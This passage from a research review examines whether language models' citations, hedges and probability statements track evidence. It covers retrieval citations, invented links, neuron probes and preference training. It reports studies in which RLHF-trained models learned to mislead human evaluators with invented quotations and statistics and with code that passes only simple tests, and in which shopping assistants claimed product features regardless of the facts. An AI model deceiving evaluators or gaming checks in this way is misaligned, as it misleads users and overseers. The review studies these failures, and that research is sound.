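Most of these experiments present the same claim in different ways. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) instead varied the evidence in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models hypotheses from biology, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models then saw up to 16 results from related published experiments, one at a time and in a standard format, and after each one stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the outcome of the experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly.

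They measured how much each result changed a model's mind by its effect on the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

Decibans measure the weight of evidence. If a model's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a change of about 6 decibans.

On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than the ones in the chat threads. Because all the results had the same format, the models must have used their content. This is good evidence that the models have part of the function.

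However, the models changed their beliefs too much. Igoe and colleagues calculated a slope that equals 1 if the model's belief and the real odds change by the same number of decibans, and is below 1 if the model overreacts. Every model was below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning. At that rate, a result that moved it from 50% to 80% justified a move to only about 54%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

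The researchers then trained Qwen with a reward based on the Brier score, much as Damani and colleagues had done for confidence in answers. Its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the remaining gap could be due to chance. They also trained a related version on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it was much worse at telling which hypotheses were true.

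## Citations attached to retrieved documents

Chatbots that search the web don't have to recall references. Software finds pages that match the question, splits them into short passages, ranks them and puts the best few into the model's input, each with a number. The model is prompted to answer from these passages and to write the number of the supporting passage after each statement. Deep-research agents repeat the search many times and combine the results into a long report.

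The model predicts "[2]" like any other token, and nothing ensures that the statement it follows came from passage 2. But retrieval puts the evidence in the model's input, so it is a good test of whether citations serve their function once the model has something to cite.

### Three ways a citation can fail

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" as an example. Suppose passage 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", passage 2 is about Berlin's nightlife, and the model answers "Berlin".

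Suppose a model is given two passages, only the first of which says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" with a citation. If it cites a passage 3, or a web address that has never existed, the source is invented. If it cites passage 2, the source is real but the citation is incorrect, because the passage doesn't show that Berlin is the capital. If it cites passage 1, the citation is correct but may still be unfaithful, because the model may have recalled "Berlin" from its weights and then picked a passage that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Some systems can't meet the last condition, because the model writes its answer first and software looks for a source afterwards.

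A correct but unfaithful citation is still useful. A page that names Berlin as Germany's capital is evidence for that claim however the model arrived at it, so *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) goes too far in arguing that such a passage has no power to confirm the claim. But the reader can't be sure that a different page would have changed the answer, which matters most when the model's memory is wrong or out of date.

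### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by adding irrelevant text to the input, which should not affect a faithful citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. The model answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different document, and asked the question again.

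The model repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. They tested one model on one set of questions and assumed that the added words didn't change how the model reached its answer. They also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added words.

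Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, made this comparison with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

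When researchers added words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for a statement, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words the rate was zero, because the researchers had chosen only uncited passages.

The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited these in 100% of cases before the change and 79–90% after it, so the later figure alone would overstate the effect of the added words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the statement in question, the added words attracted 11–20% of them.

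Most citations therefore stayed where they were, and it is unclear why the others moved. After the change, the cartoon summary contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but didn't check how often it occurs. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have found Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the wrong number.

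### Changing the fact in the passage

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where answers come from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. The table shows the four larger models they tested.

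| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

At least 84% of the claims followed the passages, so the models' answers mostly depended on them. Even when Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages, it followed the altered passage for 191 of 220 claims. But the models added a citation about as often when they ignored the passages as when they used them.

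The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5 7B, claims from memory rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off may be reasonable. The rates also depend on how carefully the passages are edited. In an earlier version of the test, a passage about 2029 could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and correcting such titles and related cases roughly halved the measured rates.

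In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5 14B gave the date from the passage, added the date it remembered and noted that the source seemed wrong. This is more informative than giving either date alone, but the smaller models almost never did it.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. It did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55. They say this is because a language model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That would defeat any such check in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original values from the passages. None of Qwen2.5 7B's 35 claims from memory therefore cited a passage that contained the claimed value, and the classifier failed to detect a contradiction in the text it was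 given.

### The citation mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes a model cite a document. They asked it each single-fact question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, an irrelevant sentence of the same structure and length. Both prompts told the model to cite the document with "[1]" if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

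After the answer, the model can either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between the logits of these two tokens. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) They then used activation patching, copying activations from one run into the other, with the same kind of recovery score that Pradhan and Goley used:

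score = (patched − distractor) ÷ (relevant − distractor)

where each term is a logit difference. If the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after the patch, the score is 0.5, which means that the patch restored half of the preference for citing. Patching from the relevant run into the distractor run shows which activations can bring a citation about. Patching in the other direction shows which ones a citation depends on.

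The researchers found three stages. In the first layers, the model connects the two mentions of the same name. Layer 0 adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, but changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation apparently marks the name as one that also occurs in the document.

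Many components between layers 10 and 20 each contribute modestly to the citation behaviour. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the behaviour, but restoring any one component usually recovered only 10–30%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model cites only if several conditions hold at once, which would make citations easy to disrupt and hard to induce. Patching identifies the components but not the connections between them, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

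In the later layers, the signals combine at the end of the answer, where a few components raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. The score can't show whether a component promotes the citation or delays the end of the sentence.

The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the decisive drivers of the citation. It should have been central if the model cited the document because it had used it to find the answer. The researchers conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut based on matching names, which runs in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They did not trace that process, so they can't show how separate the two are.

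The test also favours name matching. The relevant document mentions Uganda and the distractor is about something else, so a model that only matches names can do the task perfectly. A harder distractor would be "Uganda borders Kenya", which has the right name but not the answer. A model that cited this sentence for "Kampala" would be relying on the name alone. The Heath Ledger example suggests that some models might do this, but van Dort and Heuss did not test it.

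### Turning citations up and down

Changing these components corrected most of the citation mistakes tested. Where the model had left out citations, multiplying the output of the components that promoted citing by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of them and hardly affected the answers. Where it had cited irrelevant documents, multiplying the output of the most necessary components by 0.6 removed nine of the 13 spurious citations but made the answers slightly less accurate.

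Strengthening the components by the same amount for every question produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. Weakening them reduced both. The components therefore control, to some extent, how readily the model cites, as well as helping it distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Increasing their output slightly, to 1.1 times normal, gave the best balance.

The researchers also tested the same components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several documents. They counted a citation as correct only if the model cited every document it needed and no others. Multiplying the components by 1.2 raised the share of questions with correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the remaining failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of "[1]".

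The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64. This is surprising if the components only control citations, and it suggests that the processes for answering and citing overlap more than the patching results imply. These results come from one fairly small model, so larger models may work differently, and the mechanism was mapped on single documents and single facts.

### Dead and invented links

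The easiest failure to measure in current search assistants is a link that doesn't work. A dead link may be invented, or it may lead to a page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates these cases by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counts a link as invented if the archive has no copy of the page.

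Across ten systems, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% were invented. For Google's deep-research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3% of links were invented and 5.2% led to pages that no longer existed. For OpenAI's agent, the rates were 3.5% and 6.6%, so most of its dead links had once been real. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and real pages it never saved would be counted as invented, pushing the rates up.

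In a larger test with expert questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, though the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

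A year earlier, the problem was much worse in at least some systems. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports on a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review study in which more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. That study used a different task, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

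A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. Another language model made the last two judgements. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

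| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The last column probably makes the citations look worse than they are. When the judge was uncertain about a fact, it counted the fact as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was relevant to only some of them. Because the judge compared each claim with one source at a time, a claim that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the last two columns. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table and may do better.

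Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from two uses to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suggest that the models were overloaded with information. Another possible explanation is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

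Shorter answers seem to have fewer unsupported claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. This figure comes from a different study with its own way of judging support, so it is only roughly comparable with the figures for research reports.

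### Where research agents lose the evidence

Deep-research systems often use some models to search, others to write notes, and an orchestrator to assemble the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open systems. Among statements that needed a citation, the share supported by their cited sources, called citation recall, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

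The researchers compared what each model wrote with the material it received. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems rather than invented content. In these cases, its input supported the statement, but it left out the citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on notes that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader.

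In reports from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of the errors were instead invented content. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, made-up statistics to real sources that didn't contain them. Checking only that the sources existed would not reveal these errors.

Models that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences checked. When the AI-Q searcher summarised all the documents from a search together, the rate was 62.0%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of questions, each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points from 64.5%, without lowering the quality of the reports. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors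 were three to four points. The tracing is also imperfect, since the automatic labels matched human judgements for only 76% of sentences.

### How much function retrieval restores

Retrieval largely prevents invented sources, since most links now lead to real pages. It also makes the content of answers depend much more on evidence, as Abbas and colleagues showed by altering dates. Most of the remaining failures are mismatches between a claim and its cited source, which readers can detect only by opening the page and looking for the relevant passage.

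These failures also occur when researchers supply the documents, so difficulty finding the right ones doesn't fully explain them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems judged whether earlier papers had already addressed a research question. They claimed 38 times that a supplied paper was a near match, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept nine of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but the systems could evidently detect most of these errors after making them.

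*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) found a similar gap inside smaller models. Four models read answers written by other models, along with the source passages. Probes trained on the four models' activations identified which answers contained unsupported content, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. When asked directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the same models had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on about 15,000 labelled answers, while the models had only a prompt. But it shows that a model's activations can contain much better information about whether a text is supported than the model gives when asked.

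## What pretraining contributes and what later training adds

A model's activations often contain better information about its errors than its wording does. This gap could arise because pretraining never connects the wording to that information, or because post-training weakens a connection the base model had. Researchers can't determine which happened by testing only the finished assistant.

### Ways to separate the stages

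The easiest way to tell what pretraining contributes is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If the base model already has a fault, post-training didn't create it. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for references and found little difference in accuracy. However, a base model needs a different kind of prompt, so a poor result may only mean that the prompt didn't work. A recent base model was probably also trained on a lot of chatbot output from the web, so it may have learned some habits that earlier models got from post-training.

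Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers can compare them to narrow down when a behaviour changes. For example, OLMo 3 became better during reinforcement learning at telling sound methods from unsuitable ones. But a new stage of training usually changes the data, the objective and the format of the text together, so checkpoints can show when a behaviour changed without showing why.

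Searching the training text shows what a model could have imitated. Zhou and colleagues did this by counting phrases such as "I'm sure" in questions and answers. If a pattern is missing from the text, imitation is an unlikely explanation, but a match between text and behaviour is only a correlation.

To show that the training text causes the behaviour, researchers have to change the text and train again. This is expensive for large models, so they mostly use small models or fine-tune pretrained ones.

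### Neurons that accompany false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, applied the first of these methods to individual neurons. They asked six open models trivia questions and sampled ten answers per question from each model. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that stated the answer, separating them from filler such as "The answer is". The researchers then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, with the formula that Chen and colleagues later used for references. They averaged the contributions separately over the answer and the filler so that the filler would not dilute the signal.

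A classifier learned to pick out false answers from these averages. Its negative examples included the filler as well as correct answers, which made it less likely to select neurons that respond to any factual claim or help to build any sentence. As in Chen and colleagues' study, a penalty kept the number of selected neurons small. The researchers tuned the penalty based on both how accurately the classifier detected false answers and how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. The neurons with positive weights, the "H-Neurons" of the title, made up between one and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

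The researchers tested the classifiers on new questions, each paired with one answer. Half the answers were true, so guessing would score 50%. Some questions, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap", were about things that don't exist. For comparison, the researchers also trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers classified correctly.

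| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

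On trivia, the H-Neurons did 14 to 20 percentage points better than random neurons. They also did better on biomedical questions, with accuracy between 66.0% and 75.5%. The results on invented things are less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B the H-Neurons did worse than guessing, and in Mistral-7B random neurons already reached 80.9% accuracy. This test is the most like asking for a reference the model can't recall, so the failure in Llama-3.1-8B matters more here than a failure on trivia would.

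### What the neurons do

To see whether the H-Neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. They ran four tests, which measured how often a model

- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- adopted false information from its prompt
- abandoned a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
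- followed a harmful instruction.

All four generally became more frequent as the factor rose, and the increase was steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing an answer is one way of satisfying a request.

The trend was not always smooth. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, giving in to the user's doubts first became more common and then less common. The researchers compared the model with scaled neurons only with the unchanged model, and not with a model in which random neurons were scaled by the same amount, so general disruption may explain part of the effect.

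The second test is also hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues altered dates in retrieved passages, and when a model followed an altered date, they took this as a sign that it was using its evidence. Gao and colleagues count much the same behaviour as a fault. Turning these neurons down might therefore make a model less likely to repeat falsehoods but also less responsive to the documents it cites.

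### Tracing the neurons back to the base models

Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers, without retraining them, to the base version of each model. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the model at the end of the line, so that its output would look like an assistant's short answer. Because post-training shifts the overall level of activations, they measured the classifiers' performance by AUC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. The classifiers did better than chance in all six base models on all three sets of questions, with AUCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia. These sets did not include the questions about invented things.

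The researchers also measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's weights. They compared the direction of its input and output weights before and after, then ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). An average neuron would rank 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, so they were among the least changed. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were only somewhat above 0.5, though still significantly so in the statistical sense. A neuron whose weights stay the same can still behave differently after post-training if its input from earlier layers changes or later layers use its output differently.

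This is good evidence that a signal associated with false answers exists before post-training, but much weaker evidence about where the signal comes from. Gao and colleagues attribute it to next-word prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. But all their models learned by next-word prediction from ordinary text, so they had no models trained differently for comparison. Any model will know some facts better than others, and the same neurons might appear in one trained only on text with perfect citations.

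The answers were also too short to contain citations or hedges. *Trust, but Don't Verify* used probes and found that models represent whether a message contains statistics but not whether those statistics are valid. A closer test would be to look for a similar result in base models.

### What people and model judges prefer

Preference training strengthens whatever raters like, and raters slightly disfavoured answers that expressed doubt. They may also like citations for the wrong reasons. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people asked questions of two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

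They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Adding a term for citations gives

*P*(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s* + 0.209 × *d*))

Here *s* is the difference in strength and *d* is the difference in the number of citations, on a normalised scale. The researchers estimated the coefficient of 0.209 from the votes. Between equally strong models, an answer that is one unit ahead in citations should win 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% win rate.

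For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model split the answers into claims and check each one against the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. The "irrelevant" category includes citations to pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source. Voters would miss these faults unless they read the cited page.

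Answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways. One model won 63.9% of its contests when it had a large amount of search material and 57.6% when it had a medium amount, and models with more material tend to cite more. But a reward model trained on such votes could learn to favour citations even if the voters cared only about something that tends to accompany them. In a separate competition, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that answers with more citations got higher preference scores even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

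Expert raters behave differently. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers judge answers about scientific literature, raters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from the platform, controlling for the length and content of the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a dataset of only 169 expert comparisons, answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list were 10.1 points less likely to win.

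Hou and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to four language models, since developers often use models as cheap substitutes for human raters. The models could not open the sources, and they showed no such penalty for mismatched citations. In a further test, the researchers damaged only the reference list of one answer in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or giving the references wrong years made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The models also penalized an incorrect past year more than an impossible future year. They responded to damage in the reference list, but not in proportion to how badly it would mislead a reader.

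### Training models to win approval

Votes show what a reward might encourage, and two studies tested this by training models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training. In a question-answering task, Llama 2 7B read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model based on judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. In a programming task, the researchers rewarded Deepseek-Coder-7B for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because they had seen that human evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests.

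The researchers then hired people to judge the models' work before and after this training. They gave the evaluators three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and paid them more for correct judgements. The evaluators' approval rose in all three settings, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

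| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals. Before the training, the model's argument for the wrong answer used general reasoning. Afterwards, its argument for the same answer used what looked like quotations, including a supposed 2008 estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, "or 0.03 percent". But 0.03% of Australia's GDP was more than ten times that amount. An evaluator accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

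Wen and colleagues found invented evidence in the model's arguments both before and after training with this reward, so the reward did not teach the model to fabricate. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing, which shows that reinforcement learning improved the form of the invented evidence. The researchers had already fine-tuned the starting model to imitate human answers and arguments, so the experiment leaves open whether pretraining or this fine-tuning taught it to invent evidence.

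When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The choice of reward evidently mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a more extreme reward. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth. Its shopping assistants, versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, had been trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. In the main test, a user wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information about the cheapest product either confirmed the feature, ruled it out or didn't mention it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

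| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the model's claims depended strongly on its information. Afterwards they depended on it much less. To check whether the model had simply become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their index of indifference to truth is

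index = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. The training raised it by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it believed, rather than losing track of the truth.

Two of their other measures correspond closely to markers of evidence. "Unverified claims" state something confidently without support, and "weasel words" are vague qualifiers, as in "Studies suggest our product may help". In the shopping test, the same reward made unverified claims 55.6% more frequent and weasel words 26.8% more frequent. The increases were much smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios (9.4% and 9.9%) and on political questions (4.2% and 9.8%). Another language model did the labelling, and human participants who labelled the same kinds of text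 agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so these results are less reliable than those for claims about product features.

All these models are small and old, and nobody would now train an assistant only to please shoppers. Developers also use rewards that software can check, as in the later stages of OLMo 3, so a model gains less from sounding right. Even in the shopping setting, a different reward helped. *RLHS* (2025), the study that produced the shopping models, also showed evaluators a simulation of what happened after the conversation before they gave their ratings. This made the assistants significantly more useful than the usual immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied.

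### Does the wording come from the corpus or from tuning?

Post-trained models have a recognisable style, with polished phrasing, regular structure and frequent hedging. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this style comes from post-training. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

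The researchers first measured how closely each continuation matched a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in the collection, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, the human text matched most closely, followed by the base models' text and then the post-trained models'. Software for detecting AI-written text gave similar results. Pangram, the most accurate detector, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'.

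Some of the difference comes from the prompts, because the post-trained models received theirs in a chat format. But three of them still had detection rates 31 to 90 points higher than their base versions when given the same plain text.

Anand and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that carries part of the style, as Ji and colleagues had for expressed doubt. This direction was the average difference between the activations of a post-trained model and those of its base model, and Anand's team removed it while the post-trained model was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by at least 73 points in seven of 11 models, but by only about six points in OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. Removing random directions hardly changed the rate. Many of the altered texts were more direct and less polished, and some were also less coherent.

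This is strong evidence that post-training changes style, but weak evidence that it changes markers of evidence in particular. The researchers name hedging as part of the style but don't count hedges or citations. A model can also learn a phrase such as "studies suggest" from the corpus and use it often because of tuning, and lower overlap with the corpus doesn't separate these two effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did count hedges, and they found that preference training made models express certainty more often than uncertainty. That seems to conflict with the idea that hedging is an assistant's habit, but they studied older models' answers to test questions, while complaints about hedging are mostly about essays. Counting hedges in Anand and colleagues' matched texts, before and after removing the direction, would be an easy way to test whether post-training changes how often models hedge.

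### The missing experiment

A direct test would pretrain two matching models on texts that differ only in whether citations and hedges follow the evidence. Researchers could invent a large set of facts and decide how well supported each one is. In one corpus, well-supported facts would come with a citation to a study that other documents describe, and doubtful ones with "may". The other corpus would contain the same facts and the same number of citations and hedges, but shuffled so that they didn't indicate how well supported a fact was. Both models would then go through the same post-training. The researchers would test them after pretraining and again after post-training, on new facts whose support they could vary.

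We should expect the model trained on shuffled markers to fail, because its text contains no connection between markers and evidence for it to learn. The other model would be more informative. If it also used markers without regard to support, careless human writing would be an unlikely cause, and we would suspect next-word prediction itself or the limits of the model's memory. Training on further corpora, in which 90% or 70% of the markers followed the evidence, would show how much careless citing the training text can contain before the model's own markers lose their function. Testing again after post-training would show whether post-training repairs or damages the connection.

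No published study appears to have done this. The nearest is *It's All Training* (2026), which trained models entirely on synthetic text, including notes that used special symbols to mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. The researchers then sorted the notes the trained models wrote by which kind of symbol was more common, and checked the facts in the answers that followed. In models with about 350 million weights or more, answers were less accurate after mostly uncertain notes. In a model with 56 million weights, accuracy was the same either way, though models of every size stated fewer facts after uncertain notes. A model can evidently learn to use markers with some of their function if its training text contains them in the right places. But the study had no matching corpus with misplaced symbols, so it can't show how much the result depended on their placement.

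Other experiments altered markers in the training text but measured what models absorbed, not what they wrote. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who used random tags to mark reliable and unreliable definitions, also fine-tuned a model on definitions that used "is" and "isn't", words it should have known from pretraining. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when tested on a person's name, but not when tested on details such as the person's country. *Believe It or Not* (2025) began each training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warnings weakened the effect, but the training could still make models more likely to believe the false claims.

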